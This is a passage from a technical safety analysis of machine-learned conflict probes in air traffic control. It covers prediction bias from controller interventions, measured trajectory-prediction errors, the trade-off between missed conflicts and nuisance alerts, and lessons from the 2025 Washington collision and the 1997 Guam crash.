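The 30-second error may come from the training data, in which controllers had already resolved nearly all the conflicts.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pairs of aircraft that were on course to pass less than 5 miles apart. Controllers moved one of the aircraft in 990 cases, and the other ten pairs lost separation. A model trained on these outcomes would estimate a 1% chance of a loss of separation, which is correct for the archive. But a conflict probe has to predict what would happen if nobody acted, and for these pairs the chance of a loss is 100%.

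In symbols, for a situation x, the archive gives

P(loss | x) = P(loss | x, action) · P(action | x) + P(loss | x, no action) · P(no action | x)

Where controllers nearly always act, the first term dominates, and it is close to zero. The probe needs to estimate P(loss | x, no action). Engineers cannot get this from only the cases in which nobody acted, because controllers leave alone the pairs they judge safe, often for reasons missing from the data.

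The distortion also affects the example probe, although it learns paths rather than outcomes. If the function's inputs include nearby traffic, it can learn that an aircraft in A's position usually turns 10 degrees to the right, and it will then predict that turn. The predicted paths pass well clear, so no alert appears. A controller who relies on the empty conflict list does not give the instruction that the predicted turn depends on. Leaving nearby traffic out of the inputs reduces the problem, but the average path at a busy crossing still includes turns made to avoid other traffic.

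Ordinary testing will not expose this fault, because the recorded flights held back for testing contain the same interventions, so a function that predicts the avoiding turn scores better. An analyst should therefore ask how the engineers handled the part of each flight that followed a controller's instruction. They may have ended each training example at the first instruction, which is sensible but requires a complete record of instructions, including spoken ones.

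Another remedy, taken from tests of conventional probes, is to shift recorded tracks in time. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes how FAA engineers did this to create enough conflicts for a test, since raw traffic contains few. For example, if two flights passed the same crossing point at 10:00 and 10:40, an engineer could move the second 40 minutes earlier. Nobody was keeping these two aircraft apart, so their tracks show what would happen without intervention. The method is imperfect because either track may include a turn that a controller ordered to avoid a third aircraft, and the two flights may have met different winds.

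The shortage of real conflicts causes a separate problem when the conflict decision itself is learned. If one pair in 1,000 is a conflict, a function that never alerts is right 99.9% of the time, and training that minimises average error does little to prevent this result. Engineers can give conflicts extra weight in training, but they then have to decide how many false alerts to accept for each conflict caught.

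Averaging over possible routes can hide even a head-on conflict. Suppose half the recorded flights followed the filed route and half took a shortcut that is 12 miles away from it at some point. The predicted path there lies midway, 6 miles from each. An aircraft coming the other way along the shortcut will then appear to pass 6 miles clear, although there is an even chance that the two will meet. The prediction should improve once the first aircraft turns onto the shortcut, but if the routes divide less than 40 miles before the meeting point, that leaves less than five minutes before the aircraft meet.

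In climbs and descents, a timing error also causes a height error. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains 1,000 feet in 30 seconds, so the timing error in the crossing example would produce a height error equal to the vertical separation minimum.

### Instructions nobody entered and thresholds somebody changed

The function may also be wrong because its inputs are wrong. Suppose the radar controller asks A by radio to increase speed from Mach 0.80 to Mach 0.83, and nobody enters the change. At cruising altitude, the increase is about 17 knots, enough to produce the error in the crossing example. The radar track will soon show the higher speed, but if most such changes in the training data were brief, the function will predict a return to the old speed.

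Unentered headings are worse, because the turn can also create a new conflict. For example, a controller may turn A to avoid B and send A towards a third aircraft, C. If nobody enters the heading, the probe may keep checking A's old route against C's. UA-2 is similar, but it assumes that the controller did enter the instruction. In both cases the controller sees no alert and may conclude that the new path is clear. The remedies differ, because retraining the function will not help much when the instruction is missing. The centre has to make entry easier or get the information in some other way.

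The alert threshold is a third possible cause. With an allowance of 2 miles for prediction error, the example probe would give an alert below 7 miles, and the crossing pair at 6.8 would appear on the display. Suppose the first version had this allowance and the engineers removed it because controllers complained about unnecessary alerts. Such complaints are common. Rein and colleagues report that controllers generally thought the American probe produced an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts, and the FAA was testing changes to reduce them.

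Engineers may also require a predicted conflict to persist for three radar updates before the probe shows it, to stop alerts from flickering on and off. With updates every six seconds, this delays every alert by at least 12 seconds. Both changes are part of the slower control loop and fall under M-2, the release of a version that is worse in some traffic. The analyst should find out who chose the current threshold, what data they used and how many extra missed or late alerts they expected.

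### How accurate learned predictions are

The size of these errors has to be measured. In *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026) trained and tested a learned predictor on 29 days of radar data from UK en-route airspace, recorded in September 2019. They used 21 days for training, two for adjusting settings and six for the final test. Two of the researchers work at the Alan Turing Institute and one at NATS, the main British air traffic control provider.

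Their predictor is much simpler than a large neural network. For each recorded climb or descent, they fitted a small set of equations with six adjustable numbers. The equations step the aircraft's height and airspeed forward six seconds at a time. They stored the fitted sets in a library for each aircraft type. When a new flight begins to climb, the software draws up to 400 sets from the library and runs them all. At each radar update, it gives more weight to those that match the observed height and speed, and adjusts their numbers slightly. The forecast is the average of the remaining predictions.

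After every radar update in the test, the researchers predicted when the aircraft would finish its climb or descent and how far it would fly before then. They compared their method with the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a standard physics-based performance model, and with a simple method that assumes the aircraft will keep its present speed and rate of climb or descent.

| Method | Time error, climb (s) | Distance error, climb (nautical miles) | Time error, descent (s) | Distance error, descent (nautical miles) |
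|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADA, computed once at the start | 95.6 | 59.7 | 112.2 | 19.5 |
| BADA, restarted at every radar update | 12.7 | 43.0 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Present speed and rate continued | 9.7 | 7.7 | 18.6 | 14.3 |
| Learned equations with live correction | 5.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

The learned method had the smallest average error on every measure. The abstract reports a 64.7% advantage over the best competing method in predicting the end of a descent, but that figure is the advantage over the simple method. BADA restarted at every update did better than the simple method on this measure, and the learned method's advantage over it is 34%.

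The paper's time errors, which it gives in seconds, also don't match its distance errors. The average errors in climb are 5.2 seconds and 3.9 miles, but an airliner flies little more than half a mile in 5.2 seconds. Covering 3.9 miles in that time would require a speed of about 2,700 knots. If the times were counted in six-second radar updates, the speed would be about 455 knots, which is normal for a jet, and the average time error in climb would be about 31 seconds. This explanation also fits the results for the simple method, but not those for BADA. Until the researchers clarify the unit, an analyst should not use the five-second figure in a safety argument.

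Pepper and colleagues calculated distance from airspeed to remove the effect of wind, so a probe that relies on a wind forecast will have larger errors in distance over the ground. Their average errors also combine predictions made early in a climb with those made just before it ended. For a probe that looks 15 minutes ahead, the relevant error is the one at 15 minutes, which is probably larger than the average.

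The results by aircraft type show how a shortage of training data can increase prediction error. The training set held 16,931 climbs by the Boeing 737-800 but only 61 by the Boeing 787-10. The average distance error for the 737-800 was 4.3 miles in both climb and descent, while for the 787-10 it was 5.3 miles in climb and 6.7 in descent. For the 787-10 in climb, the simple method did slightly better than the learned one. These comparisons are rough, since the test included only 15 climbs and 12 descents by the 787-10.

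Some results were poor even with many training examples. The training set had 1,878 descents by the Dash 8, a regional turboprop, but the simple method still predicted its descents better than the learned equations did. Turboprops often descend at a fixed rate, which the simple method assumes. Descents in general also depend heavily on local procedures and on instructions to reach a certain height by a certain point, and the learned equations do not represent either.

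The software also sometimes produced a path that climbed or descended at less than 500 feet a minute, the legal minimum in UK airspace once a controller has cleared the change of height. The researchers treated such a path as a failure and chose the number of sets partly to keep failures to about 5% or below. The designers of a live probe would have to decide how it handles these failures. If the probe drops the aircraft from its comparisons, every conflict involving that aircraft becomes a missed alert.

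### From prediction errors to missed conflicts

The number of conflicts a probe misses depends on the geometry and the threshold as well as the average position error. The FAA tests that Rein and colleagues analysed measured missed conflicts directly, although the probe was a conventional one and the results are now 14 years old. The engineers ran about 17,000 time-shifted encounters from the Washington control centre through a simulation. They counted a late alert as a miss, because the probe eventually predicted almost every conflict. Under its existing settings, the probe caught up to 91.6% of conflicts in time. The engineers also tested 30 experimental settings, largely to reduce false alerts, and the best of these caught 91.0%.

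Alerts were therefore late or missing for roughly one conflict in 12, and nearly all of these were late. For a probe of this kind, UA-6 deserves at least as much of the analyst's time as UA-1.

A similar test with traffic from the Chicago centre produced a hit rate of 93.9%, which rose to 98.9% when the engineers left out encounters in which a flight was well off its route. This was reasonable, because alerts about such flights would have made the false alert rate look worse than it was. But an aircraft also counts as off its route when it is flying a heading that nobody entered into the software. The higher figure therefore measures how well the probe works when its route information is right, and an analyst who used it for UA-1 would leave out one of the main causes.

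Research on learned systems often measures something other than alerts. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 94.1% success rate in the densest scenarios for software trained to resolve conflicts by itself in simulated traffic. This rate counts conflicts the software resolved, so it doesn't show how often a probe would warn a controller.

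The design does suggest another cause of missed alerts, because each simulated aircraft takes account of only the three nearest aircraft. In a real sector, three aircraft might be flying parallel to another, 10 miles away, and never come closer, while a fourth approaches it head-on from 40 miles and will reach it in two and a half minutes. A learned probe with the same limit would not consider the fourth aircraft. An analyst can find this kind of omission by reading the list of inputs, without understanding the trained function.

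### The time between an alert and a turn

The table gives a time budget for checking the five-minute limit in UA-6. The six seconds for the radar come from Pepper and colleagues' UK data. The other figures are illustrative assumptions, which a centre would have to replace with measurements from its own operations or simulator.

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A new radar position arrives and the probe recalculates | 6 | 6 |
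| The planning controller notices the alert | 20 | 26 |
| The planning controller checks the pair and decides that the conflict is real | 30 | 56 |
| The two controllers agree on a solution | 20 | 76 |
| The radar controller waits for a gap on the frequency and gives the instruction | 15 | 91 |
| The pilots read it back and set the new heading | 15 | 106 |
| The aircraft rolls into the turn and completes it | 20 | 126 |

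If the alert appears five minutes before the loss of separation, the aircraft will have turned with 174 seconds to spare. In the crossing example, the closest approach comes 16 seconds after the loss of separation. If the radar controller wants to leave a margin by having the aircraft pass 7 miles apart, A has to turn about 10 degrees to go behind B.

If the alert appears two and a half minutes before, only 24 seconds remain after the turn, and the same 7 miles would require a turn of about 54 degrees. An airliner at this speed turns about one degree a second in a normal bank, so the turn would take far longer than the 20 seconds in the budget. A climb or descent might still work in time, since 1,000 feet takes 30 seconds at 2,000 feet a minute, but any delay on the radio would use up the margin.

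The second step is the least certain. In the American system that Rein and colleagues described, the probe's alerts appeared only at the planning controller's position. Rein and colleagues warned that a controller working a sector alone, especially under high workload, would probably look at that display little or not at all. An accurate, early alert could therefore have no effect, which makes it a class 3 or class 4 scenario. Conflict Alert avoids the handover between controllers by making the labels of the two aircraft flash on the radar controller's display, but it comes much later.

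### Whether controllers find what the probe misses

A missed alert does no harm if a controller spots the conflict anyway, but controllers with a probe may search less carefully than those without one. Although all the experiments on this question used conventional or simulated aids, people's reactions to a missing alert probably depend more on how often the aid is right than on how it works internally.

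Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which controllers and pilots share decisions. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, with an inaccurate aid, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. This is direct evidence for the concern behind UA-1, but it does not show how large the effect would be across a normal range of traffic.

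Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared aids that made different kinds of error. Controllers with a reliable aid detected conflicts better and sooner than controllers without one. Performance dropped significantly when the aid was imperfect. It tended to be worse with aids that missed conflicts than with aids that gave false alarms, but this difference was only marginally significant.

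Results from their 2010 journal article appear in the review by Rein and colleagues, who divided each difference from unaided performance by the standard deviation. With an aid that caught 67% of conflicts and never gave a false alarm, the result was 0.07, or practically no benefit. With an aid that caught every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts, it was 0.49, a moderate and statistically significant benefit. The second aid was also right more often overall (75% against 67%), so the type of error may not fully explain why it helped more.

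The near-zero result is consistent with Metzger and Parasuraman. An overall score combines the conflicts that the aid caught with those it missed, so a gain on the caught conflicts can cancel a loss on the missed ones.

An older experiment, published by the FAA in 1989, provides contrary evidence. Participants watched a simulated radar display while an aid reported most, but not all, conflicts through a message in the lower left corner. The researchers expected participants to depend increasingly on the aid and to become slower and less reliable at finding the conflicts it missed, but the results did not support this. However, watching a display is easier than running a sector, so the participants may have had enough attention to spare to keep searching for themselves.

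In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared two degrees of automation. They gave 204 university students a simplified control task with 30 conflicts, of which the automation missed six. For half the students, the automation resolved the other 24 itself. For the rest, it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students had to decide which pairs were in conflict. Both groups resolved about the same share of the six missed conflicts, but the students with the fuller automation took 12.1 seconds longer, which would be a tenth of the time budget above.

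The students also resolved fewer missed conflicts when they were busy. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average, on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. If this holds for controllers, they will be least able to make up for the probe's misses in heavy traffic. That is uncertain, because the participants were not controllers and the effects of mental state have varied between experiments. The same researchers had earlier found that students reacted more slowly to missed conflicts when their trust in the automation rose. Griffiths and colleagues could not replicate that result, and across both groups higher trust was associated with resolving more of the missed conflicts.

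On balance, the experiments support treating reduced searching as a credible cause of harm, but they do not provide a rate that an analyst could use. A calculation with invented figures shows why the rate matters. Suppose that controllers without a probe overlook 1% of conflicts. The centre then introduces a probe that misses 8%, and controllers deal with every conflict it shows. If they overlook 5% of the conflicts that the probe misses, the overall rate falls to 0.4%, even though they overlook five times the share they did without a probe when they have to find conflicts themselves. If they overlook 20%, the overall rate rises to 1.6%, and the probe has made the sector less safe. At 12.5%, the overall rate stays at 1%. A centre can estimate the probe's miss rate from recorded traffic, but it can measure what share of the missed conflicts its controllers overlook only by putting them in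 a simulator and leaving out some alerts.

Records of losses of separation show that such failures also occur outside the laboratory. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that happened even though an automated conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may have to choose between looking for conflicts themselves and examining the possible conflicts the tool presents, since they cannot do both at once. If so, a controller who does not trust the tool too much can still overlook a conflict it missed, because its other alerts took up the controller's time.

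## Tracing nuisance alerts and their effect on controllers' reliance

The Swedish study suggests that unnecessary alerts use up the time in which a controller would have found a missed conflict. If so, they belong in the hazard analysis even when each one is harmless. Three rows of the table of unsafe advisories cover them. UA-3 is a false alert, issued for two aircraft that would pass safely. UA-4 and UA-10 are nuisance alerts, which may be correct but give the controller no useful information. UA-4 is issued for a conflict the controller is already handling, and UA-10 for one already resolved.

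### Why a good detector gives mostly false alerts

Suppose the example probe checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are real conflicts. It detects 95% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other pairs. On average it gives 9.5 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so only about one alert in six is real, even though the probe classifies 99.5% of all pairs correctly.

If p is the share of pairs that are real conflicts, h the share of those that the probe detects, and f the share of harmless pairs that it flags, then

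P(conflict | alert) = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is very small, harmless pairs outnumber conflicts so heavily that most alerts are false even if f is tiny. If 100 of the 10,000 pairs were conflicts, 66% of the same probe's alerts would be real, but with a single conflict only 2% would be. For half its alerts to be real in the original case, without missing more conflicts, the probe could flag only about one in 1,050 harmless pairs.

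Test results can look much better than the probe's performance in service because engineers often add conflicts to their test data, for instance by shifting recorded tracks in time. If half the pairs in a test are conflicts, 99.5% of this probe's alerts will be real. An analyst should therefore recalculate that percentage using the conflict rate of the sector where the probe will be used.

The 0.5% also depends on which harmless pairs the engineers count. If a coarse filter has already discarded 9,000 of them, the same 50 false alerts are 5% of the remaining 990. The number of false alerts per hour does not depend on this choice, so it is better for comparing two probes.

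### What fewer false alerts cost in missed conflicts

Engineers can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, so that the probe needs stronger evidence of a conflict before it alerts. The probe then misses more real conflicts, as the table shows for 100,000 pairs with 100 real conflicts. The calculation starts from the 95% and 0.5% rates above, on the assumption that the probe's scores for conflicts and for harmless pairs follow two normal curves of equal width.

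| Conflicts detected | Conflicts missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 2,900 | 3% |
| 95 | 5 | 500 | 16% |
| 90 | 10 | 164 | 35% |
| 80 | 20 | 36 | 69% |

Raising the share of alerts that are real from one in six to about two in three quadruples the number of missed conflicts. Conversely, catching four more conflicts adds 2,400 false alerts. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so a centre would need to calculate these figures from its own traffic.

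Designers of safety alerts usually choose a low threshold because, as Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) explain in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a missed conflict does far more harm than an unnecessary action. This is a good argument for any single alert, but a weaker one if a long run of false alerts changes how controllers treat the next real one.

Look-ahead time involves a similar trade-off. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn 20 degrees in 12 seconds. A short-term alert that does not use the flight plan will warn of a conflict that the turn is about to remove. Delaying the alert would avoid this false alert but would also shorten the warning of real conflicts. A probe that looks 15 minutes ahead leaves much more time for aircraft to change course.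 Only better predictions can reduce both false alerts and missed conflicts at the same time.

### Seven kinds of nuisance alert

Better predictions would still leave many unnecessary alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of "nuisance alert", a term they use to include false alerts. The table shows how the seven kinds apply to a conflict probe.

| Kind | Example | Unsafe advisory |
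|---|---|---|
| No action necessary | One aircraft will turn away before the two meet | UA-3 |
| Controller already acting | The radar controller has just given the turn | UA-4 |
| Somebody else's problem | The alert appears in a sector that the conflict does not affect | None |
| Too intrusive | The alert keeps flashing after the controller has read it | None |
| Another form of separation | A pilot has agreed to keep clear of the other aircraft by sight | UA-4 |
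| Repeat | The alert returns after the controller has judged the pair safe | UA-3 |
| Tracking error | The software treats one aircraft as two | UA-3 |

The table of unsafe advisories has no row for two of these kinds, so an analyst should add one for each. Retraining the learned function would help mainly with the first kind. For most of the others, the centre would have to give the probe more information, such as the controllers' instructions, or change what the display shows and to whom.

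### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking its silence to mean that all is well. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, attribute the distinction to earlier work by Meyer. False alerts tend to reduce compliance, while failures to alert tend to reduce reliance.

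A low threshold can therefore make a controller both slow to act on alerts and too confident in an empty conflict list. In the top row of the threshold table, 97% of alerts are false but the probe misses only one conflict in 100. A controller who had worked with that probe for a year would have good reason to put off checking an alert and to stop searching when there was none. Asking controllers whether they trust the probe would mix up the two attitudes, so it is better to measure how soon they check an alert and how often they search for conflicts when the list is empty.

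Wickens and Colcombe tested the effect of the alert threshold on student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while watching a display of nearby traffic. In both experiments, the standard alert classified 60 of 80 aircraft correctly. It missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alerts in the first experiment, and missed 4 and gave 16 in the second. The pilots complied less when there were more false alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that fewer misses can justify more false alerts.

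That conclusion may not extend to a conflict probe. More than half the aircraft in the experiments were on conflicting paths, and even in the second experiment 42 of the 58 alerts were real. The results support accepting some false alerts, but they are weak evidence about a tool for which five out of six alerts are false.

Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from other fields that people do better without an aid that is less than 70% reliable. They apply this threshold to the share of alerts that were useful. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, reliability means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, and the example probe scores 99.5% on that measure. If the 70% rule uses the same measure, it cannot show whether controllers would be better off without the probe.

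### From frequent alerts to a warning without effect

The four classes of scenario deal with one unsafe advisory at a time, but a nuisance alert often causes harm later, when a correct alert does not lead to safe action. To find these cases, the analyst can start from such a correct alert and ask what the people involved had learned from earlier ones.

False alerts can slow the controller's response. The time budget for late alerts allowed the planning controller 30 seconds to check a pair, so 50 false alerts take 25 minutes to check. Suppose the controller gets into the habit of finishing other work first, which adds 40 seconds. If the alert comes five minutes before the loss of separation, 134 seconds still remain after the turn. If it comes two and a half minutes before, the aircraft would lose separation before completing the turn. This is a class 4 scenario because the alert reaches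 the controller but the response fails.

A controller may suppress an alert after judging a pair of aircraft safe. If one of them then begins to climb while the alert is still suppressed, the controller gets no warning of the new danger. This belongs in class 3. Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that a suppressed alert may not return when controllers need it. They propose something like a snooze button, which would bring the alert back after a set time, or when the predicted loss of separation was, say, 45 seconds away instead of 75. People also mute alerts physically. In the 1990s, an accident investigation found that someone at an FAA facility had muted the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

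Managers or engineers may switch off alerts for a whole area, or raise the threshold until complaints stop. They make these changes in the slower control loop, and the controllers on duty may not know about them.

Poor feedback between controllers and engineers makes all three more likely. Allendoerfer and colleagues transcribed a conversation in which a pilot asked why a correctly flown approach set off low-altitude alerts. The controller blamed the warning system's map of safe altitudes, saying "they've got the grid set up at the wrong altitudes", and did not know if or when anyone would fix it. The explanation was plausible, but the controller apparently had no effective way to get the problem corrected. The researchers recommend that facilities study the logs of manual suppressions to find places with nuisance alerts like these. They also warn that having many suppression zones would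 make it easier to switch on the wrong one.

### What a learned probe may change

The effects in this part are inferences from how learned tools work, not findings from studies of controllers using them.

A learned probe may produce more flickering alerts than a conventional one. Suppose its predicted miss distance for a pair of aircraft averages 5.2 nautical miles but varies randomly between updates, with a standard deviation of 0.3 miles. The prediction will fall below the 5-mile threshold in about a quarter of updates. With an update every six seconds, the alert will reappear about twice a minute. Conventional alerts also flicker, but a probe that has learned both a filed route and a common shortcut may also switch its prediction from one to the other after a small change in heading.

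Engineers can reduce flicker by using two thresholds, so that an alert appears below 5 miles and disappears only above 6 miles. However, some alerts will then stay on the display after controllers have resolved the conflict (UA-10).

Some alerts may also have no visible reason. The learned function might predict that an aircraft will take a shortcut because most flights do, and warn of a conflict on that path. The alert may be right, but it will seem senseless to a controller who sees two filed routes that never come close. Designers of the example probe could draw the predicted path on the display, but not every learned tool produces one. Controllers who cannot check the reason for an alert will probably judge it by how often earlier alerts were right. If so, a record of one correct alert in six would reduce compliance more than it does with a conventional probe.

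Retraining could make this worse. Controllers learn where a tool tends to give false alerts, and engineers build suppression zones around those places. A new version may give false alerts elsewhere, while the old zones keep suppressing alerts that are now correct.

### Three counts of unnecessary alerts

The best evidence from real operations concerns conventional short-term alerts, not conflict probes. Three sets of results are often quoted, but their definitions differ too much for the percentages to be directly comparable.

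Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts were unnecessary. In their longer 2007 report, they describe comparing alert logs from five American en-route centres with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other. They found no relevant communication for 62% of 231 alerts, and none of those alerts led to an operational error, such as a loss of separation for which the controller was responsible.

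This method takes the lack of a response as evidence that an alert was useless. If an alert led a controller to check a pair of aircraft and correctly decide to do nothing, it would count towards the 62% that received no response. Some alerts that did receive a response were also redundant. Across en-route and terminal facilities (those handling traffic near airports), 67% of the aircraft that received a response got it before the alert began. Adding 67% of the remaining 38% to the 62% gives 87%, which matches the researchers' upper estimate of the share of alerts that gave controllers no useful information.

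Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks instead of voice recordings. They classified 47% of 497 alerts from five facilities as false, meaning that no loss of separation was pending. Wickens had also commented on the FAA team's analysis, and the two samples may overlap, so treating them as independent would be unwise.

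The highest false-alert rate comes from *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (2024), by Diack, Blundell and Li of Cranfield University. They studied 315 short-term alerts recorded in West African upper airspace over 11 months of 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed each alert and accepted only two as true. The other 313 are 99.4% of the total, but the paper gives 99.9% in its summary and 99.99% in its results.

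| Study | Alerts | What counted as false or unnecessary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | 231 en-route alerts | No recorded response and no operational error | 62% |
| Wickens and colleagues | 497 alerts | No pending loss of separation, judged from radar tracks | 47% |
| Diack and colleagues | 315 alerts | Fewer than two aircraft, or distances that stayed above the set minimum | 99.4% |

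Suppose a controller responds to an alert by turning an aircraft, and the turn prevents a loss of separation. Friedman-Berg and colleagues would not include that alert in their 62%, because the controller responded. Under a strict application of the Cranfield test, it and every other successful warning would be false alarms, because the aircraft never came too close.

However, the definition does not explain most of the Cranfield result. In 229 cases, the software showed one aircraft as two and issued an alert, because it failed to match the radar track with the position the aircraft broadcast. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. Even if all 57 alerts involving two real aircraft had been useful, 82% of the total would have been false. These false alerts were largely due to a fault in one installation, so the figure is a poor guide to alerts elsewhere.

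The number of nuisance alerts also depends on the type of traffic. In the American sample, 52% of the aircraft involved in en-route alerts had some special status, such as being military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights whose movements the controllers had agreed beforehand. A centre with little traffic of this kind might have far fewer nuisance alerts with the same software.

A percentage also does not measure how often alerts interrupt a controller. The 315 alerts in West Africa amount to slightly less than one a day. Even so, seven of the 26 controllers whom Diack and colleagues surveyed said that they inhibited the alerts, and 19 said that the false ones increased their workload. These are self-reports from a small group, but they suggest that some controllers will inhibit even infrequent alerts if the alerts are almost never right.

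### Whether controllers stop responding to real alerts

People who hear too many false alarms may ignore a true one, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues consider it a serious danger in air traffic control. They cite studies from other fields, including one in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. They also cite 11 accidents investigated between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not notice an alert or did not act on it properly. But accident files include only the failures, and Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that their own data do not show how nuisance alerts affected controllers' performance.

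Wickens and colleagues looked directly for evidence that false alerts reduce controllers' reliance on alerts and did not find it. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses to them or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert began.

This study is the strongest operational evidence against a cry-wolf effect, but a comparison of only five facilities can easily miss such an effect. If each facility counts as one data point, the correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The study also compared facilities with more and fewer false alerts, so it could not show how controllers would behave with almost no false alerts, or when five in six alerts are false, as in the worked example.

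A review for the FAA (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020, *ATC Signaling Systems*) suggests that the effect was absent because controllers are professionals who follow their traffic closely. Controllers who find most conflicts themselves do not depend much on the alert, so its false alarms are unlikely to do harm. For the same reason, their quick responses to true alerts may be weak evidence of how they would respond to an alert for a conflict they had missed.

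Slow responses are equally hard to interpret. In the FAA data, when a controller's first action came after the alert and was an instruction to change course, altitude or speed, the median delay was about 88 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues think these controllers were more likely waiting to see how the situation developed than distrusting the alert. None of these cases ended in an operational error.

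The protection that Wickens and colleagues observed may be weaker with a conflict probe. An attentive controller has usually had time to see the problem before a short-term alert appears, but a probe's alert often comes before the controller has assessed the situation. The controller then needs the alert more and has less independent knowledge to judge it by. The studies of short-term alerts therefore cannot rule out a cry-wolf effect with a learned probe, although the extra time would make a slow response less dangerous.

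### The conflict alert at Washington in 2025

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the conventional short-term conflict alert in the control tower. The alert began 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart (Soper, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

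*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy's statement to Congress, describes how the controller responded to the conflict. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. A brief transmission from the helicopter blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew replied that they could see the aircraft and asked to keep clear of it by sight, as they had about a minute and a half earlier. The controller agreed.

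This is another class 4 scenario in STPA. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert, which gives pilots the other aircraft's position and an instruction, could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. Homendy attributes the controller's weaker response to workload, time pressure and the expectation that the helicopter would keep clear. The controller recalled noticing the conflict during a normal scan, so it is uncertain how much the conflict alert contributed to the response.

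Wilson (2026) told the same NTSB meeting that conflict alerts were common at the airport and were presented the same way regardless of the conflict's severity. She called desensitization a concern but did not find that it had delayed this controller. The tower relied heavily on helicopter pilots to keep clear of other traffic by sight, and American alert systems cannot detect when a pilot has agreed to do so, which probably explains many of the alerts. Nearly all of those alerts would have been a nuisance, but an alert for a pilot who was watching the wrong aircraft would have looked the same.

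In *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02* (2026), on the D.C. collision, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts more noticeable and meaningful according to severity, and then train controllers to use the improved system. These were two of its 50 recommendations, and the board attributed the collision mainly to other causes. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on repeated warnings, and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* adds inadequate data sharing. The collision is a reason to examine how controllers respond to frequent alerts, but these findings do not show that nuisance alerts caused it.

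### The inhibited warning at Guam in 1997

Nuisance alerts at Guam led to the complete loss of the minimum safe altitude warning, a function of the FAA's radar system there that alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 struck high ground about three miles from the island's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The altitude warning is for terrain, not conflicts, but a conflict probe could fail in the same way.

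The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes how the warning was switched off. In March 1993, staff prepared new settings to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. The settings restricted the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, leaving about 96% of the area within 55 nautical miles unprotected. The staff reportedly meant the change to last only until someone found a better solution, but no record of the agreement exists. The change took effect in February 1995. An evaluation that July noted that the warning was inhibited, but the setting remained, and a new software version carried it over in April 1996.

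The NTSB found that a working system would have warned the radar controller about 64 seconds before impact, which was enough time for the controller to alert the crew through the tower and for the crew to avoid the accident (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) gives the probable cause as the captain's poorly briefed and executed approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It lists as contributing factors that the FAA deliberately inhibited the warning and failed to manage the system adequately.

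In the STPA of a conflict probe, the corresponding unsafe decision would be to suppress alerts in part of the sector without recording who approved it, what risk it created or when it should end. At Guam, the July 1995 evaluation supplied the missing feedback, but the FAA did not restore the warning until 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that reduced nuisance alerts to an average of 18 a day. It then tested the warning from the air at 23 other sites and found another inhibited area, at Florence, South Carolina, that nobody had known about.

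## Predictions that change with the traffic without anyone noticing

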